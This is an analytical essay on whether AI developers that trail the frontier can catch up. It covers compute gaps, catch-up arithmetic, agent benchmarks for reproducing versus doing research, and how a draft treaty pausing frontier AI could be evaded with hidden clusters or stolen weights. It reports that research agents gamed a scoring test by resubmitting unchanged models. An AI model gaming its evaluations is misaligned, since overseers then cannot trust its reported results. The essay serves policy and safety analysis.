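In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that companies so far behind probably can't make up the difference through efficiency, because a better method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times more efficient, the leader still has more than ten times as much effective compute.

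Epoch doubts that followers will invent better methods faster than leaders, because a leader can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI also produced the transformer, the scaling laws and the first reasoning model. However, a shortage of chips does push a company to take risks on efficient designs, as DeepSeek did.

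Copying methods also favours the follower less than one might expect, because leaders read their rivals' papers too, and open-weight developers publish more. The leader also keeps improving its models while the follower trains a new one. Distillation does favour the follower, but Epoch estimates that it doesn't help enough to close a tenfold gap.

The best evidence against this argument comes from Epoch AI's own data. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026, less than two points below GPT-5, which had come out five and a half months earlier. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training, and OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵, 11 times as much. The GPT-5 figure is speculative. The comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 is similar and has the same weakness. But if the figures are roughly right, a follower has already nearly matched a leading model using about a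 tenth of the training compute.

Time explains how both can be true. If catch-up progress makes a given capability cheaper by a factor of R each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's current level after

delay in years = log(10) / log(R)

The delay is about two years at R = 3, one year at R = 10, about nine months at R = 20 and less than seven months at R = 60. A follower can therefore overcome a tenfold gap by copying if it accepts this delay. When Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 in January 2026, OpenAI already had GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7. Kimi K2.5 therefore doesn't contradict Epoch's argument, which is about reaching the frontier while it moves.

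The comparison also covers only training compute. Developers need chips for experiments too, and these take up most of a leader's budget, so a follower that relied on its own research would also be short of compute for experiments. Epoch says its evidence is limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that lets a company with little compute overtake the leaders. It thinks the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Export controls could widen the gap in compute, it says, although Chinese companies might smuggle or rent more chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

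### Why a steady lag does not show that a follower could lead

A follower that stays four to seven months behind is improving as fast as the leader, but a simple model shows why it might not be able to keep up that pace alone.

Suppose a follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds g points a year on some index of ability, and copying adds more when the leader is further ahead, at a rate of k for each point of the gap:

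follower's progress per year = g + k × gap

If the leader advances by r points a year, the gap settles where the two rates are equal:

gap = (r − g) / k

OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gain of about eight ECI points, so r is roughly 12 points a year. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026 was also about eight points. A follower would stay eight points behind if it did no original research (g = 0, k = 1.5) or if it got half of its progress from its own research (g = 6, k = 0.75). Both followers would improve at the same rate for as long as the leader kept advancing.

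If the leader stopped improving, the first follower would approach the leader's last level but never pass it. The second would pass it after about 11 months and then continue at six points a year, half the old pace. Both would improve more slowly as the gap closed, because there would be less left to copy.

Real followers don't fit the model exactly, but it shows what the lag figures leave out. Estimating g requires knowing how much of a follower's progress came from ideas that no leader had already tried. Some of it certainly did. DeepSeek published GRPO before OpenAI released o1, and leaders have had reason to study DeepSeek's designs. But benchmark scores don't distinguish original methods from copied ones.

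The average lag also describes a group of companies rather than any single one. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have taken turns producing the best open-weight model, and each can learn from the others' weights and papers. The average compares the leaders with whichever of the group's models was best at the time, so it is shorter than the lag of any one developer that was sometimes behind the rest. A developer without such peers to learn from might fall further behind, even if it could still see what the leaders had achieved.

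## AI agents set to reproduce research and to do new research

Experiments on AI agents can separate reproduction from original research better than comparisons of companies can, because the experimenter decides whether to give an agent a published result to reproduce or a question with no published answer. Comparing companies can't show how much of a follower's progress was original. Developers increasingly use agents for their own research, so if agents were good at copying and poor at discovery, they would help followers more than leaders.

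### Reproducing machine-learning papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 papers that a major machine-learning conference had highlighted in 2024. Each agent received a paper with some clarifications from its authors, and had to write all the code and run the experiments. It could search the web but not look at the authors' code. The testers then ran the agent's code on a fresh machine, so that agents got no credit for typing in the published numbers.

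For each paper, the testers and one of its authors drew up a tree of requirements, with 8,316 individual requirements across the 20 papers. A submission passes or fails each one based on whether the code for a step is correct, whether it ran, or whether the result matches the paper's. Each branch of the tree gets the weighted average of the scores below it. If a paper's main experiment counts twice as much as its side experiment, an agent that meets 60% of the requirements for the main experiment and none for the other scores (2 × 60% + 1 × 0%) / 3 = 40%. A language model grades the submissions because human experts needed tens of hours to grade each one.

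In the first results, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged only 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts.

A second benchmark from the same year tests how much hints help. In a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed level of error on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three, through 21 successive records. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned these into 19 tasks. The agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next. It may get no hint, an outline of the new code, a description in ordinary language, a short paper explaining the change, or a combination of these.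 Its score is

fraction of speedup recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

If the old record is ten minutes and the next is eight, an agent that gets down to nine minutes scores 50%. Zhao and colleagues found that agents using models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini struggled to reproduce the records even with detailed hints, much as the laser builders who had only written sources failed to build a working laser.

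### Later reproduction scores

Agents have improved a great deal since. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published scores of 80% to 93% for four recent models on a simplified version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it. On that version o1 had scored 43.4% in 2025, though with a different grader. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the simplified and full versions. The new scores therefore show that agents can write most of the code for a published paper, but not how often they would reproduce its results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review, found no newer scores on the full benchmark.

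Qwen's table also includes MLS-Bench-Lite, which asks agents to improve existing machine-learning methods.

| Model | PaperBench, code only | MLS-Bench-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 | 46.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 | 49.9 |

The two tests use different scales, so the lower numbers in the last column don't prove that improving a method is harder than reproducing one. Qwen3.8-Max scores highest at reproducing papers but lowest of the four newest models at improving methods, as one might expect of a model from a company that follows others. But Alibaba ran the PaperBench tests itself and took its rivals' MLS-Bench-Lite scores from a public leaderboard, so some of the difference may come from how the tests were set up.

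Agents do worse in other sciences, on tests that require working results. *PRBench* (2026) covers 30 computational physics papers. The best agent scored 34%, and none reproduced a paper from start to finish. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 papers in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, many of which need specialised simulation software. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% but scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 papers. None of the ten agents tested reached that threshold on any of 71 other papers. The agents could read the published numbers but often failed to produce valid evidence for them.

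### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on new research, using questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is working on data unlike its training data. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and separate credit for renting chips. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

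They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected all its initial approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. AI reviewers kept telling both agents that their papers were not good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished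 with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

In the toy search, a team could implement the right idea badly and reject it. These agents ran that risk repeatedly. A follower is better protected against it, because an agent that knew someone had built a working detector would have had reason to suspect its experiments were flawed instead of concluding that no detector could work.

The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest models because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. They also did not ask the same agents to reproduce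 the two finished papers, so the study shows that agents failed at new research but does not measure how much better they would have done at reproducing existing research.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study also published in August, had a much more positive result. The researchers asked agents to find training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in language models. The ten behaviours included deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong.

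Five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score. It posted the result to a forum that the other agents could read, then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or train on a stronger model's outputs. On each of three to five benchmarks, the experimenters calculated

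share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, which rewards improvement on all of them. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, whereas closing 50% of one and none of the other gives zero.

The agents made progress on all ten behaviours. The top method for each also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never been told about. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

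For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The average was 8.6 hours for the four behaviours where at least one human idea helped without damaging the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents learned from every result. The agents' best score is also the highest of about 150, so it probably includes some luck. It is fair to conclude that agents with rapid feedback beat people without any, but we don't know how well the researchers would have done with the same feedback.

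It is also unclear how much the agents discovered. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and for power seeking, 95% used one established family of training methods. When the experimenters required more novel methods, results on a separate behavioural audit improved for power seeking and worsened for sycophancy. The agents had no answer to copy, but people had chosen the problem, built the tests and published most of the ideas behind the methods.

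Agents can also game a clear test. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the greater danger is in research that is hard to check, where agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice.

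### Solved and unsolved mathematics

Mathematics gives a cleaner contrast, because a proof is either valid or not and checking it doesn't require training a model. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems whose answers are known but kept private. A model that solves one isn't copying, but like someone replicating earlier work, it can assume that a solution exists. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in a single run. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

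Astra did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed or studied hundreds of problems that remain open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) consists of 68 of the most interesting and difficult from a list of 652. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

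In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another unreleased model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and OpenAI's release accounted for many of these. So a quarter of a set chosen for its difficulty was solved within about two months. Epoch's count includes solutions from outside its own tests, regardless of cost, so it cannot be compared directly with Astra's score of two.

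The October manuscripts have not been fully checked. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained about an earlier set of ten results.

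OpenAI had published those ten in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. They also show how hard it can be to tell discovery from copying. OpenAI said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature.

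In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the computing needed to find the August solutions cost roughly $2,000. If that covers all ten, the average is $200, which is less than Astra's limit for a single Erdős problem. Willison read the figure as applying to each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Adamczewski and Bloom counted every failure and chose especially hard problems, which may explain Astra's low score better than the budget does.

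### What might cause the gap

Research could be easier for an agent that has a known target, a quick test of success or a question chosen by someone else. The experiments differ in which of these they provide.

| Task | Did anyone have an answer? | Could the agent check its own success? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, code only (2026) | yes, and the agent could read it | partly | 80–93% |
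| PaperBenchX | yes, and the agent could read it | partly | 13 of 93 fully reproduced |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | yes, but the answers were private | partly | 97.6% |
| Automated alignment | no | yes, with a score for each attempt | beat untested human ideas on 7 of 7 behaviours |
| Unpublished AI research | the authors did, privately | no | both papers rejected |
| Erdős problems | no | yes, but only pass or fail | 2 of 68 within the budget |

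A quick score seems to help agents at least as much as a known answer does. The alignment agents had no answer to copy, but they could see whether each attempt was better than the last. The agents on the unpublished papers had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence, and they failed at this. Lean can definitively check whether a finished proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether a failed one was close.

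The agent did not choose the question in any of these tests. Researchers at the frontier have to decide which problems are worth years of work and millions of dollars, whereas a follower can be guided by the leader's choice. The tests therefore don't measure how well agents choose problems, a part of discovery that may be especially hard to automate.

Several other differences could exaggerate the gap. Mathematicians and earlier AI systems had already solved the easier Erdős problems before the selection was made. Models from 2026 may also have trained on the 2024 papers in PaperBench, and perhaps on their authors' code, although the rules forbid looking at that code during the test. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the original test and to their solutions. Selective reporting could instead understate the gap, because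 a developer can announce its agents' discoveries without disclosing their failed attempts.

The speedrunning benchmark avoids most of these problems because it gives agents the same task with and without hints. Rerunning it with current models would be one of the best ways to measure how much an AI follower gains from knowing what worked.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

The gap between reproducing research and doing new research appears to be narrowing fast in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) concluded in July that AI systems had already made significant research contributions on their own. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25% of new mathematics preprints in August, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution in 6%.

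In AI research, agents have improved most on tasks with a clear score. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best result rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. Agents have improved even more on the NanoGPT speedrun. In 2025 they struggled to reproduce its known records, but Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment in which the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline by searching for improvements themselves.

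Developers make larger claims about their own research, though the published details mostly concern well-defined tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's detailed safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), doesn't mention this. In the same report, OpenAI concludes that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" programming sessions, but a language model judged which sessions succeeded.

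Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten unwanted behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little work, but the agent was approaching a standard that Anthropic's own staff had already passed.

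There is no comparable evidence yet that agents can manage an open-ended AI research project. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may matter less than it seems, because nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier development depends on such projects. If most of it consists of improving results on clear measures, agents could help the leading companies advance even before the agents' judgement improves.

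Agents could also reduce how much money a hint saves. In the toy search, a leader expected to spend $105 million and a follower with a shortlist expected to spend $25 million. If agents made every test ten times cheaper, those costs would fall to $10.5 million and $2.5 million. The follower would still spend about a quarter as much as the leader, but it would save $8 million instead of $80 million. Testing ideas that need a large training run would not become that much cheaper, because most of the cost of such a run is chips.

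Agents can also act on a hint sooner. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quoted in September, wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. He worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions in response.

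## What a secret or unregulated developer could achieve

A developer that hides from regulators or works in a country without regulation can use hints from the regulated leaders to keep following them at a lag, as long as they keep advancing. If a ban stops the leaders from advancing, the developer must do original research to get past the last public systems.

### If the leaders slow down or pause alone

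The best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in 2026. Whether rules that slowed the leaders would shrink that lag depends on how much of its own research the follower does. In the simple model of a steady lag, with g for the follower's own yearly progress, k for its rate of copying and r for the leader's pace, the lag in years is

lag = (1 − g/r) / k

The earlier comparison had two followers, both eight months behind a leader gaining 12 points a year. One only copied, and the other got half its progress from its own research. Suppose regulation halves the leader's pace to six points a year. The copier slows down too and stays eight months behind, but the follower with its own research gradually catches up. So a slowdown could eliminate the leaders' lead over a capable rival while leaving their lead over a weak one almost unchanged.

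*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the paper estimates that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) similarly assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

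These estimates use today's lag as a forecast, which probably makes the pause look too short. A follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader, and in the model even the follower that did its own research took about 11 months to pass a leader that had stopped. Leaders may also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. On the other hand, a follower that saw a chance to lead might spend more, and some of the paused companies' staff might join it. Six months is a reasonable guess for catching up. Moving clearly ahead would probably take longer, but there is little evidence for the estimate of a couple of years.

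The United States might not need an international agreement on AI if it could keep its lead by other means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that strong export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights could let the country govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term.

DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on better chips and performed no better. It concludes that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop progress in the countries they target. But it also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek also built V3 while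 the leading American developers were still releasing new models. Its success shows that a developer with restricted chips can follow the leaders closely, but it doesn't show how fast that developer could advance without them.

### A draft agreement to stop the frontier

The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors at MIRI is the most detailed description of what a freeze might involve. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and existing models could stay in use. The researchers acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and describe their numbers as best guesses.

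The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval from inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list, while smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) must keep them at a declared site where inspectors can monitor their use.

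An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed, 16 of them provide

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds = about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year

The table shows how long this small group of chips would need for various amounts of training, and how long a state's hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need at the same utilisation.

| Training compute | What it corresponds to | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
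|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | runs above this need approval | 18 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | limit on further training of existing models | 6 months | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | limit on all training | 5 years | 3 days |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1, including its base model | 20 years | 12 days |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-5, by a speculative estimate | over 300 years | 6 months |

DeepSeek's own figures support this arithmetic. Training V3, which accounts for most of R1's compute, took 2.788 million chip-hours. That would take about 20 years on 16 chips and less than 12 days on 10,000.

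Scher and colleagues estimate that the small group's 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years instead of five, because they assume 50% utilisation and low-precision arithmetic, which doubles an H100's top speed. At that rate, training R1 would take eight years. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic at low precision and still needed the equivalent of 20 years on 16 chips, so the slower rate seems the better guide.

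A small outsider would also run short of memory. The draft limits unmonitored groups of chips to the memory of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. R1's 671 billion weights take up 1,342 gigabytes at two bytes each, before counting the working memory that training needs. The outsider would have to choose a smaller model, because training for longer would not solve the memory shortage.

A secret developer would have little reason to retrain R1, since anyone can download the weights. Its ability to improve an existing model matters more. DeepSeek spent $294,000 turning V3-Base into R1. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or just over a year on 16 chips. A developer with 16 chips could therefore attempt a similar stage of reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, but only about once a year, and DeepSeek failed several times before it found a method that worked.

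### Why the draft restricts research as well as chips

The 20 years would shrink if methods kept improving. Sixteen H100s could match R1 in a single year of training once the compute needed had fallen twentyfold. If it falls by a factor of R each year, that takes

years = log(20) / log(R)

which is 2.7 years at the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated and one year at the twentyfold rate that is Scher's best estimate for recent models. The training run comes on top of the wait. An outsider that chose the best moment to start would finish after about 3.7 years at the threefold rate and 1.7 years at the twentyfold rate.

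Lawful developers would benefit from the same progress. R1 took four times as much compute as the draft allows. Without limits on research, a developer at a monitored site could match R1 within the rules after about 15 months at the threefold rate, or six months at the twentyfold rate. The list of approved methods exists partly to prevent this.

Scher and colleagues give this steady improvement as one of three reasons for restricting research. To keep the same degree of control with threefold improvement each year, governments would have to cut the cap from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor such computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

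They also worry that algorithms could improve suddenly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate, and a similar discovery might come with little warning. Somebody might also find a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, and limits designed for today's methods would not cover it.

The draft would therefore prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training methods that undermine monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The authors concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Finke agrees that a limit on training compute would not by itself pause AI, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

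### Whether catching up would stay so fast

The threefold and twentyfold rates come from years in which leaders spent billions of dollars and everyone else could learn from their work. A ban would remove much of what made catching up fast. The draft forbids governments to let anyone publish, fund or teach prohibited research. Companies could still sell access to their existing models, so an outsider could use these as teachers up to the last public level, but no stronger teacher would appear. The rates also depend on the leaders because each measurement starts with a developer reaching a new score at great expense, then tracks others as they reach it more cheaply. Under a ban, outsiders could keep making old results cheaper to reproduce, but they would have no new ones to copy.

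Fewer people would also be working on the problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that if governments made this research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because investors would withdraw and most people and companies obey the law. Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced.

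How much this would slow progress depends on how much the missing researchers would have contributed. Suppose a fraction e of the effort remains, and the yearly improvement, measured in powers of ten, falls to e^λ of its old value. The time for a twentyfold fall in compute becomes

years = log(20) / (e^λ × log(R))

If λ = 1, a tenth of the effort brings a tenth of the progress. If λ = 0.5, a tenth of the effort brings almost a third of the progress, because fewer researchers get in each other's way less and work on the most promising ideas first. Both values of λ are only illustrations.

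| Effort remaining | R = 3, λ = 1 | R = 3, λ = 0.5 | R = 20, λ = 1 | R = 20, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10% | 27 years | 8.6 years | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 270 years | 27 years | 100 years | 10 years |

Estimates of how long such a cap would hold range from three years to centuries, so nobody can claim to know. The shorter times may be more realistic at first, because outsiders would begin with published methods that nobody had fully exploited, free data, and strong open-weight models to learn from.

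### Who would do the research

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. The lower figure comes from the draft agreement, which counts 2,708 names on the papers or announcements for six leading models and rounds the total up to 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such list. It suggests that a much smaller group is critical. The head of Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model.

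If effort fell to between 1% and 10%, the equivalent of 50 to 500 of those 5,000 people would still be working. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists 199 authors. A few hundred people scattered around the world might achieve little, but a government that brought them together could staff a project the size of DeepSeek's.

The threat of prison also affects governments least. Scher distinguishes secret state projects, established companies that generally obey the law, and rogue academics, who would probably make progress slowly if at all. The 1–10% estimate is most convincing for companies and academics. Researchers working for a state that had decided to cheat would have its protection, and might have no choice about taking part. Even so, anyone who joined such a project could report it, and Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to discover these projects.

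### How much research fits on a few chips

Many important ideas took very little compute to test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for every experiment in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. Limiting developers to eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would limiting them to the amount of compute used to train GPT-2.

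One of them is the transformer, which took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips from 2016 to develop. Sixteen H100s could repeat all those experiments in under two hours. They would need just over a day for FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a transformer's main calculation. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they produce exactly the same result more efficiently and can be checked without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Barnett concludes that neither caps on compute nor American export controls are likely to slow the discovery of better algorithms dramatically.

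These figures understate the compute that research takes. They cover the experiments that appeared in a successful paper, but not the failed attempts, the earlier work it built on or most of the later tests at large scale. Barnett also had to omit innovations that closed developers kept secret, and did not study reinforcement learning.

The compute required is also growing. It rose about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation of this kind would need 10²⁴ FLOP, or five years on 16 H100s. But researchers might manage with less if they had to. DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, although Barnett warns that companies tend to cite their own work.

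Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic about small groups. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they reconstructed the improvements in pre-training between 2012 and 2023 and found that two changes accounted for most of the gain. Switching to transformers from LSTMs, an older network design, made training about 350 times as efficient at the scale they took as typical of 2023. The Chinchilla rule multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and everything else they included by only 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,400-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a millionth of that 2023 scale, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold.

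If the biggest improvements work best in large models, a cap on compute stops small groups from using them and might also keep those groups from noticing that they had found one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an improvement can look unremarkable in a small test, and that some might even make a small model worse.

But their evidence doesn't show that the necessary scale is beyond a small outsider. The 2023 figure is for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in less than four weeks. A small outsider could have tested both of the big changes at a scale where their benefits were clear. The cap would matter for ideas whose benefits appear only at 10²⁴ FLOP or more. We don't know how many such ideas exist, because Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million weights and extrapolated to larger scales.

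*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models and illustrates the extreme case with a formula. Let T be training compute, A the quality of the available algorithms and C the resulting capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 20, adds no capability until the developer gets more chips. A secret developer that can't get more chips could therefore make major discoveries and be unable to use them.

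But the same paper suggests another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were building ever larger models. If chips had been scarce, they might have looked for different algorithms. Barnett likewise thinks that strict caps could push researchers towards ideas that take little compute to test and are useful in small systems. If so, a determined group with few chips could discover more than the record of the past decade suggests.

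### A hidden cluster

These limits would matter much less to a state with 10,000 hidden H100s. In a year, it could carry out about 30 training runs of R1's size, or a few large ones and thousands of experiments. At $2 per chip-hour, a year's use of the cluster would be worth about $175 million. This is close to what MiniMax ($141 million) and Z.ai ($216 million) each spent on research compute in a year, and about 3.5% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai stayed close to the leading developers on such budgets, but they were following those developers' work. No developer has advanced the frontier of general-purpose models with that amount of compute in recent years.

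Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of about this size, and believed in 2025 that large secret state facilities did not yet exist. They warn that governments may start to build them as the stakes become clearer. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in enforcing limits on research.

Ideas that work in small experiments can fail in larger ones, so a covert team with a smaller hidden cluster would eventually want a large one. Under the draft agreement, most large clusters would be supervised. Scher therefore puts particular value on having inspectors check the training code at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods.

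### Stolen weights and AI researchers

A state that stole a leading developer's weights could skip replication. It would have the stolen model's full capability immediately, and possibly models the developer had never released. It could also train student models on the stolen model's full output probabilities, and nobody could cut off its access. Scher thinks AI companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

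A ban would make the theft more valuable. If the leading developers stopped advancing, a stolen model would stay at the frontier indefinitely instead of going out of date within months. The thief still would not have a method for building something better, but it would start from the best model anyone had trained rather than the best anyone had published.

The thief might then use the model to do the research. Scher argues that most AI research currently requires both human experts and compute, but that it will require only compute once AI systems are good enough at it. A government would then not need to recruit hundreds of specialists who might reveal the project. It could run many copies of one AI researcher on hidden chips and use other chips to test their ideas.

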